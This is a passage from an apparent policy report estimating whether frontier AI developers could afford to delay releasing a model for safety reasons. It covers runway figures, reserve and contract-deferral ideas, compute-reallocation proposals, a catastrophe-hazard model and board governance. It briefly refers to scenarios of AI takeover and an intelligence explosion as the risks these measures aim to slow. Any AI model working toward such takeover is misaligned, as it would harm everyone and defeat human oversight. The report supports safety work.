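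Zhipu's estimate of its runway also became irrelevant because a higher share price let it seek much more money. Its shares listed at HK$116.20 and briefly reached HK$2,980 in June. In July it sought about $4 billion by selling 19.8 million new shares at a discount of 7% to 13%, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI launches US$4 billion Hong Kong shares offering* (2026). That was about seven times what it had raised in January, for roughly half as many shares. At the cash burn rate in its prospectus, $4 billion would last almost seven years. Zhipu also planned to raise another $2.2 billion in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026). By the end of August the shares had fallen 60% from their peak, so a company that had waited for a better price might have raised much less.

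MiniMax's estimate is harder to check. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that its current assets fell by only $44 million in the last quarter of 2025, to $1.01 billion. That is about $15 million a month, well below the $41 million a month its forecast implied, though new investment or unpaid bills could have hidden some of the burn. Spending then seems to have risen. The Standard reports that MiniMax's revenue grew by 283% in the first half of 2026, to $116.6 million, while its adjusted loss more than doubled. That loss had averaged $21 million a month in the first nine months of 2025. If it is now about $42 million a month, the money MiniMax had after listing would last a little over three years instead of almost five.

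### Choosing the scenario

The choice of scenario can matter more than the company's finances. For example, a new company might plan to spend $10 million on preparations and then $8 million a month, and expect revenue of $9 million a month.

| Method | Money the company needs |
|---|---|
| Airline: preparations and three months of costs, no revenue | $34m |
| Nuclear operation: the company's own forecast | Enough to start operating; none after that |
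| Nuclear operation with a six-month shutdown, if all costs are fixed | $48m after starting |
| Hong Kong, pre-commercial: 125% of a year's costs, if revenue doesn't count | $120m |

A test that ignores revenue is easy to check, because the regulator doesn't have to judge a sales forecast that the company has reason to exaggerate. But it can be needlessly harsh on a company whose customers have signed long contracts. If the test counts revenue, someone independent should choose the forecast. Bank regulators take a middle course by setting the assumed withdrawal rates themselves. Those rates were too low for the runs of 2023, but banks couldn't change them to get a better result.

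The period a financial test covers should match the danger. Depositors can withdraw their money in a day, so 30 days is a long time for a bank. A reactor takes years to dismantle, so its fund has to last for decades.

### How often to check and who sees the result

| Rule | When someone checks | What the public sees | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline fitness | Before the first flight, then regular monitoring | The application and decision, except confidential parts | No permission to start, or loss of it later |
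| Nuclear operation | At licensing or transfer, otherwise when the NRC sees a need | The decision; companies often keep forecasts confidential | Refusal or extra conditions |
| Nuclear decommissioning | Every two years, more often near closure | The fund's balance | The owner makes up the shortfall |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Daily at the largest banks | Quarterly averages | Notice to the regulator and a recovery plan |
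| Chapter 18C | Before listing | The prospectus, with cash burn and runway | No listing by this route |

A single check is cheap, but companies can prepare for it, and its result soon goes out of date. Zhipu's finances, for example, changed greatly within six months. Continuous checks cost more and can still be too slow, since a quarterly average would have been useless to depositors in a two-day run. Checks after specific events, such as a change in an airline's ownership, are a cheaper compromise if the regulator picks the right events.

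Publishing the result helps investors and customers spot a weak company, and makes it harder for a regulator to ignore one. But it can also cause a crisis. Silicon Valley Bank's customers rushed to withdraw their money after it announced a loss and a plan to fix it. Publication can also discourage a company from using its reserves. In March 2020 regulators encouraged banks to draw on their liquid assets to keep lending, but banks generally kept their liquidity ratios well above 100%, partly because they feared how investors would react to a lower figure. Keeping the result confidential avoids these problems, but outsiders then have to trust the regulator to act on it. The Federal Reserve's supervisors knew about many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses more than a year before it failed, but did not make the bank fix them in time.

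## How the developers compare and how the figures could guide decisions

Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta could probably each finance a three-month hold on a new model, while SpaceX might have to raise money first. The table below compares the five companies on the same measures. For Google DeepMind, Meta's AI unit and xAI, it uses the finances of their parent companies (Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX), because none of the parents publishes full accounts for its frontier AI work.

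| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet | Meta | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid funds | $263bn | $137bn | $265bn | $83bn | $51bn after debt and leases |
| Commitments for the next year | $70bn | Not published; spending of $145bn planned | Not published; capital spending above $200bn planned | Not published by year; about $825bn in all | Not published; new chip lease will cost about $8bn a year before interest |
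| Cash burn, third quarter of 2026 | About zero | About $11bn | $9.1bn | $2.1bn | $10.0bn |
| Conditional or unfinished funding | Up to $77bn of optional convertible notes | About $5bn still sought; last Nvidia payment unconfirmed | Unsold part of share offerings of up to $84.75bn | $82.5bn of forward and later share sales | $40bn chip lease awaiting signature |
| Delay capacity | 29–43 months | 11–44 months | About 42 months | About 22 months | 1–8 months |
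| Quality of evidence | Full accounts, but some contract terms unknown | Mostly leaks and investor documents | Group accounts only | Group accounts only | Group accounts and a mixed AI segment |

The ranges for Anthropic and OpenAI cover both flat revenue and a 25% fall in revenue. The figures for Alphabet and Meta assume that they keep burning cash at the third-quarter rate and cut nothing. SpaceX's range is very rough. The same formula gives eight months at its third-quarter burn, but one month at the spending it has forecast for the fourth quarter. The calculation subtracts all of SpaceX's debt from its cash, so the company could last longer if it didn't have to repay its lenders soon.

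All five companies ordered computing power before they knew how much of it they could sell, and they depend on many of the same suppliers and investors. They differ most in how easily they could stop spending more cash than they bring in. Alphabet and Meta could do so by building data centres slightly more slowly. OpenAI would have to sell much more or get out of some of its spending plans. In 2025 it kept only 33% of its revenue after the direct costs of serving customers, below its 46% target, according to The Decoder. Anthropic spent only about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 on computing for paying customers, though the two companies may define these costs differently.

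OpenAI's range is wide mostly because outsiders don't know enough about its contracts. Anthropic's obligations are also uncertain, even though it has published accounts. Augment points out that Anthropic's $895.4 billion of commitments excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that it may have to pay under agreements without fixed amounts. If those payments fell evenly over ten years, they would cut Anthropic's delay capacity at its higher computing bill from 36 months to about 29.

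### A three-month hold, step by step

Suppose a developer has almost finished a model, and its board wants to know whether the company could hold the model back from January to March 2027 if the safety tests went badly. The board can work out most of the answer before the test results arrive.

A developer using these figures would start with the cost. The next table applies the same assumptions to Anthropic and OpenAI. It assumes that the new model would have raised revenue by 10% to 25%. In the low case no customers leave, and in the high case customers who provide 10% of revenue leave at once and stay away for a year. The costs of extra testing are a guess.

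| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three months without the new model | $17.0bn | $13.0bn |
| Sales the new model would have added | $1.7bn–$4.2bn | $1.3bn–$3.3bn |
| Sales lost when existing customers leave | $0–$6.8bn | $0–$5.2bn |
| Further testing and security | $0.1bn–$0.5bn | $0.1bn–$0.5bn |
| Total cost | $1.8bn–$11.5bn | $1.4bn–$9.0bn |
| Liquid funds above the minimum balance | $227bn | $100bn |
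| Share of those funds used | 1%–5% | 1%–9% |

The total leaves out bills that the developer would owe even if it released the model on time. Anthropic's rent to SpaceXAI, for example, would come to $9.3 billion over the hold. Counting it would nearly double the high estimate.

Next, the board would compare the cost with the developer's slack. In the high case, the hold would use up less than two of Anthropic's 36 months of delay capacity. OpenAI would lose about one of its 13 months, assuming level revenue and no cuts to its planned spending. Neither company would come close to its minimum balance.

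Competition, rather than a lack of cash, is probably what stops a developer from accepting a hold of this length, because three months could use up its whole lead. The calculation is still useful because the board can use it to tell whether money or competition is the obstacle. If a hold would cost 5% of spare funds and the managers still resist it, raising more money won't change their minds, but an agreement with rivals or a regulation that makes everyone wait might.

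The board's third job is to find the contract or funding term that would cause trouble first. It could list every large payment, loan condition and promised investment for the next year and mark the ones that depend on releasing the model. No public document suggests that any of Anthropic's funding depends on a release. Anthropic could also save little on its contracts during a hold. Mowshowitz relays a Wall Street Journal report that it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". Cancelling the SpaceXAI lease on the first day of the hold would save almost nothing, because the lease requires 90 days' notice. The terms of Anthropic's $15 billion credit line are not public. If they include a minimum level of earnings, that condition could be the first to cause trouble, though losing the credit line would shorten delay capacity by only about two months.

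OpenAI would have more reason to worry about its stock market listing, which it expects in the first half of 2027. A hold in the first quarter could push the listing into the autumn. OpenAI could survive that delay in the 13-month scenario, in which its funds reach the minimum balance around the end of January 2028. It would have a much more serious problem if the listing fell through because investors took the hold as a sign of a dangerous product.

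Finally, the board would write down its estimate before the safety findings arrive. The record could be a single page with the expected cost, the longest hold the company could finance, the term that would bind first and the assumptions behind each figure. Once the findings arrive, managers who want to release the model have a reason to overstate the cost, and those who want to wait have a reason to understate it. Silicon Valley Bank's managers loosened the assumptions of their stress tests after the bank started failing them, and an earlier record makes such a change easy to see.

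Anthropic may need such a record soon. According to Rijo, its amended prospectus says that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress, which would trigger extra safety rules. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace training and release, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" (Hindustan Times). Nobody can check that promise against Anthropic's finances unless the company has said how long it could afford to wait.

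A record could also backfire by giving a developer with little money a respectable excuse for not holding a model back. A board that would otherwise have held it back might accept "We cannot afford it" as a reason not to. But whether the developer can afford a hold has no bearing on whether the model is dangerous. A developer whose record shows that it could pay for a year-long hold can't plausibly use the excuse, and one that finds it could pay for only a month should raise money, cut spending or renegotiate its contracts before it trains the model.

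### Proposals and illustrations

Several groups have proposed measures that could use figures like these. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) sets out the AI Futures Project's plan. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes moving resources away from risky automated AI research once it passes a set threshold. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer they jointly own.

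| Measure | Status | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve for delays | Illustration | Pay a developer's bills during a hold |
| Right to defer computing payments | Illustration | Reduce cash burn during a hold |
| Delay figures for outside evaluators | Illustration | Test a claim that the developer cannot afford to wait |
| Audited disclosure of computing use | AI Futures Project proposal | Show whether a developer has slowed down |
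| Moving computing power away from capabilities research | AI Futures Project and IFP proposals | Slow progress while keeping chips in use |
| Compulsory catastrophe insurance | Trout's proposal | Give an insurer a reason to check the developer's precautions |

### A reserve for delays

A reserve could cover a developer's full cash burn during a three-month hold. For Anthropic, with its higher computing bill and a 25% fall in revenue, that would be about $23 billion, or 9% of its liquid funds. The reserve could earn interest in the meantime. Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic earned more than $1 billion of interest on its cash in the first half of 2026. But Anthropic would give up whatever else it would have bought with the money, probably more computing power.

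The reason to set the money aside is that a rich developer may otherwise spend its slack on racing. In *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that safety might fall behind. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself. A company that believes this will always have an urgent use for spare cash. Trout lists financial distress and competition as separate reasons for companies to take too little care, and more money does not reduce the competition.

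A reserve could have rules like those for the funds that pay for dismantling nuclear reactors. The developer would keep the money in a trust outside its control, and the trustees would release it only for a hold that an outside evaluator had confirmed. But a developer with $23 billion in a trust might feel free to spend the rest of its cash, and end up no better prepared. The reserve would therefore have to come on top of a minimum balance, checked by someone other than the developer.

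The trust also doesn't guarantee that the developer will use the money. A board that fears losing its lead could leave the trust untouched and release the model, though it could no longer give unpaid bills as the reason.

### Computing contracts with a right to defer

A deferral right would let a developer postpone part of its computing bill if it held back a model for safety reasons. Suppose Anthropic could defer a quarter of its higher bill for three months at a fee of 10%. It would put off $7.3 billion of payments and owe an extra $0.7 billion later. Deferring would make the hold more expensive but leave Anthropic with more cash during it.

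OpenAI would gain more from such a right, because avoiding half of its planned cost increase would extend its delay capacity from 13 months to 21.

Suppliers would have good reasons to refuse a deferral or charge a lot for it. Many have borrowed to build their data centres and need the rent to repay the loans. A supplier could accept a deferral if another customer wanted the chips in the meantime, but that customer might be a rival of the developer. If several developers held back models in the same month, suppliers would have few other customers and could run short of money themselves. So deferral rights would work best when only one company holds back a model, and an industry-wide pause would need a different arrangement with lenders.

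The contract would also need to define a safety hold, or a developer could use the clause whenever sales were disappointing. An outside evaluator could certify the reason for a hold, but would need access to the safety tests and enough independence to refuse certification.

### The AI Futures Project's plan

Larsen and Dean published their plan in November 2026, and warn that they wrote it quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail. Under the plan, developers would regularly publish how they use their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. Developers would then move some of that computing power away from research that makes models more capable.

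Each company would first log every job run on its chips, including the type of work, the user, the kind of chip and the hours used. It would convert the hours into a common unit, since new chips do much more work per hour than old ones. It would then classify each job, using AI and people, and publish the totals. Work that improves both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work, which stops a company from relabelling its ordinary research as safety.

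The plan includes an example of a developer before and after the change. The totals don't reach 100% because of rounding.

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI from taking over and they want governments to use the time to set up something more lasting.

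This plan would need much less financial slack than a pause, because the chips would stay in use and many would bring in revenue. The example developer gives customers 2.7 times as much computing power as before, but its revenue would rise by much less. Gan cites research that estimates the short-run price elasticity of demand for language models at just above one, so a 10% price cut would increase use by only slightly more than 10% and revenue would barely grow. If every developer moved chips to customers at once, prices could fall enough to cancel out most of the revenue from the extra sales. A developer that did this alone, with customers already waiting, would do better.

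Most of the cost would come later, from the delay to the next model. A developer would also have to trust that its rivals were following the same rules, and the audits matter most for establishing that trust. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), outsiders can check the amount and allocation of computing power with methods that exist now or will soon. But companies don't yet keep the records these checks require. Anthropic told investors that it plans its computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and its estimate of safety's share of research computing relied on rough labels covering one week.

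Gan also describes a White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and let independent auditors assess their controls. The accord doesn't set aside any computing power for safety or require the companies to publish how they use their computing power.

IFP's proposal would move resources only after automated research had passed a risk threshold, while the AI Futures Project's would start in January. Waiting avoids slowing useful work too early, but a developer would have to notice the danger in time and still have the money to respond.

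### Gan's model of who should give up capacity

A developer that needs more computing power for safety can take it from customers or from capabilities research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this choice over an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top experts at nearly everything. At the start, capabilities research gets 50% of the computing power, customers get 45% and safety gets 5%. Total computing power doubles every six months.

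The speed of progress depends on the research share x, the total computing power K and a factor φ for how much the current model helps with research:

Speed of progress = φ × √(x × K)

Speed scales with the square root of the research share, so halving the share cuts speed by 29%. This delays the last milestone from month 18 to month 22.

The danger in any month depends on three things:

Hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

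Here h is the danger of having a model of the current strength for a month, k is the danger of each further step forward, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower progress lengthens the time spent with each model, which adds to the first danger, but it also gives researchers more time to build up S. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). This probability is 75% in the baseline, where policy does not change.

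A regulator limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the value they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth, and forbids delaying any milestone by more than 12 months. Within those limits, moving a constant share of computing power from customers to safety raises safety's share to 14.8% and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. For the same loss to customers, giving safety more than a third of the computing power at first and returning it later cuts the probability to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against all later dangers. If the starting probability is 25%, the same early allocation cuts it to about 14%.

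Whether customers alone should give up computing power for extra safety work, or capabilities research should too, depends on how many of the research chips customers can use once that research is finished. If they can immediately use all of them, their share of computing power will rise from 45% to 95%. Slowing the research would postpone that gain, so the computing power for safety should come from customers alone. If they can't use any of the freed chips, their share stays at 45%, a delay does them little harm, and capabilities research should give up computing power too. The dividing line is a customer share of 63.5%.

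This line depends heavily on the inputs. If the regulator accepts three times the loss to customers, it rises above 100%, so capabilities research should contribute whatever customers can use. The same happens if capabilities research starts with more than 64% of the computing power. At least 73% of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to paying customers, so Gan concludes that Anthropic should slow capabilities research before taking more from customers. But that 73% includes free users and internal work, so the true research share could be below 64%.

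Taking chips from capabilities research would also be better for Anthropic's finances than taking them from customers, at least in the short run, because it loses no sales today. In the constant-share case, the computing power that serves customers falls by about 22%. If Anthropic made that cut and its revenue fell by the same proportion, it would lose about $3.7 billion a quarter.

The probabilities are much less reliable than their decimal places suggest. Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project and describes the results as a scenario, not an estimate. The baseline assumes that the danger ends once AI can outperform top experts. In a test where the danger continues after that point, one of the policies leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%. The model also includes only one developer, represents its rivals as a deadline, and measures customers' losses as an index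 of value, not in dollars.

The advice to spend early on safety is better supported than the answer about who pays, though it could reverse if safety research became much more productive as models improved. Gan also finds that fixing the shares before knowing how well safety research works adds less than 0.3 percentage points of risk with the baseline inputs, and at most about 1.1 points when those inputs vary. But if the safety work also speeds up capabilities, the added risk can reach about 11 points. A developer therefore has little reason to wait for better information before setting computing power aside, provided it can tell which safety work also speeds up capabilities.

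### Showing delay capacity to outsiders

Evaluators who checked a developer's computing records could also check its delay capacity. This would help them assess a developer's claim that it had to release a model for financial reasons. Anthropic has already promised some evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which could include these figures.

A developer could inflate its figure by counting credit it might not be able to draw, choosing a small minimum balance or signing a huge contract the day after reporting. Assumptions about contracts matter most, and account for nearly all of the gap between OpenAI's figures of 13 and 44 months. Evaluators should therefore choose the scenario themselves, read the largest contracts and ask for a new figure whenever the developer signs another one.

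Publishing a low figure could also reduce a developer's financial slack. Suppliers could ask for upfront payments and customers could look for a more secure provider, though developers, unlike banks, have no depositors who can withdraw their money in a day. A rival that knew a developer could finance a hold of only two months might time its own release to cause the most damage. It would be safer to give evaluators the full calculation in confidence and publish only whether the developer could finance a hold of, say, six months. A listed company would also have to make sure the evaluators kept its unpublished figures secret and didn't trade on them.

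If a developer's accounts were kept secret, the public would have to trust evaluators to speak up when the developer falsely claimed it couldn't afford a safety measure. The evaluators and the developer could agree in advance that the evaluators may publicly contradict such a claim without revealing the accounts.

### Who can decide to spend the money

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation permits its directors to pay for an expensive hold on a model's release but doesn't require them to. Directors who released the model on time could say they had fairly balanced the interests of shareholders and the public.

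The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of Anthropic's board and remove those directors, according to the company's amended prospectus. It could therefore replace them if they refused to hold back a dangerous model, but the prospectus doesn't describe any power for the trust to order a hold itself. Replacing directors also takes time, so the trust is better suited to choosing cautious directors in advance than to stopping an imminent release.

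The founders separately control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Reuters reports that a majority of the seven co-founders decides how to use it, so four people can outvote every other shareholder. This protects managers from investors who dislike a costly delay, but it protects them equally if they decide not to delay. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks the trust's members look more like a good governance body than an AI safety body.

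OpenAI's structure gives cost less weight in safety decisions. Since its reorganisation in October 2025, its business has also been a public benefit corporation, controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the directors. Under conditions that Delaware's attorney general set at the time, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. The foundation's safety committee can also halt a release. However, the two boards had largely the same members when the new structure began, so the foundation may not be much of an independent check.

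Anthropic's directors could therefore use a delay figure to weigh the cost of a delay against its benefits, while OpenAI's should decide on safety grounds alone and use the figure to work out how to pay for the delay. But someone at OpenAI must first decide that a proposed delay is a safety matter, and a manager worried about money could describe it as an ordinary question of when to launch a product.

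At Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, the people who run the AI unit don't control the money they would need during a hold. DeepMind's leaders could ask to hold back a model, but Alphabet's managers decide how much cash and how many chips they get while they wait.
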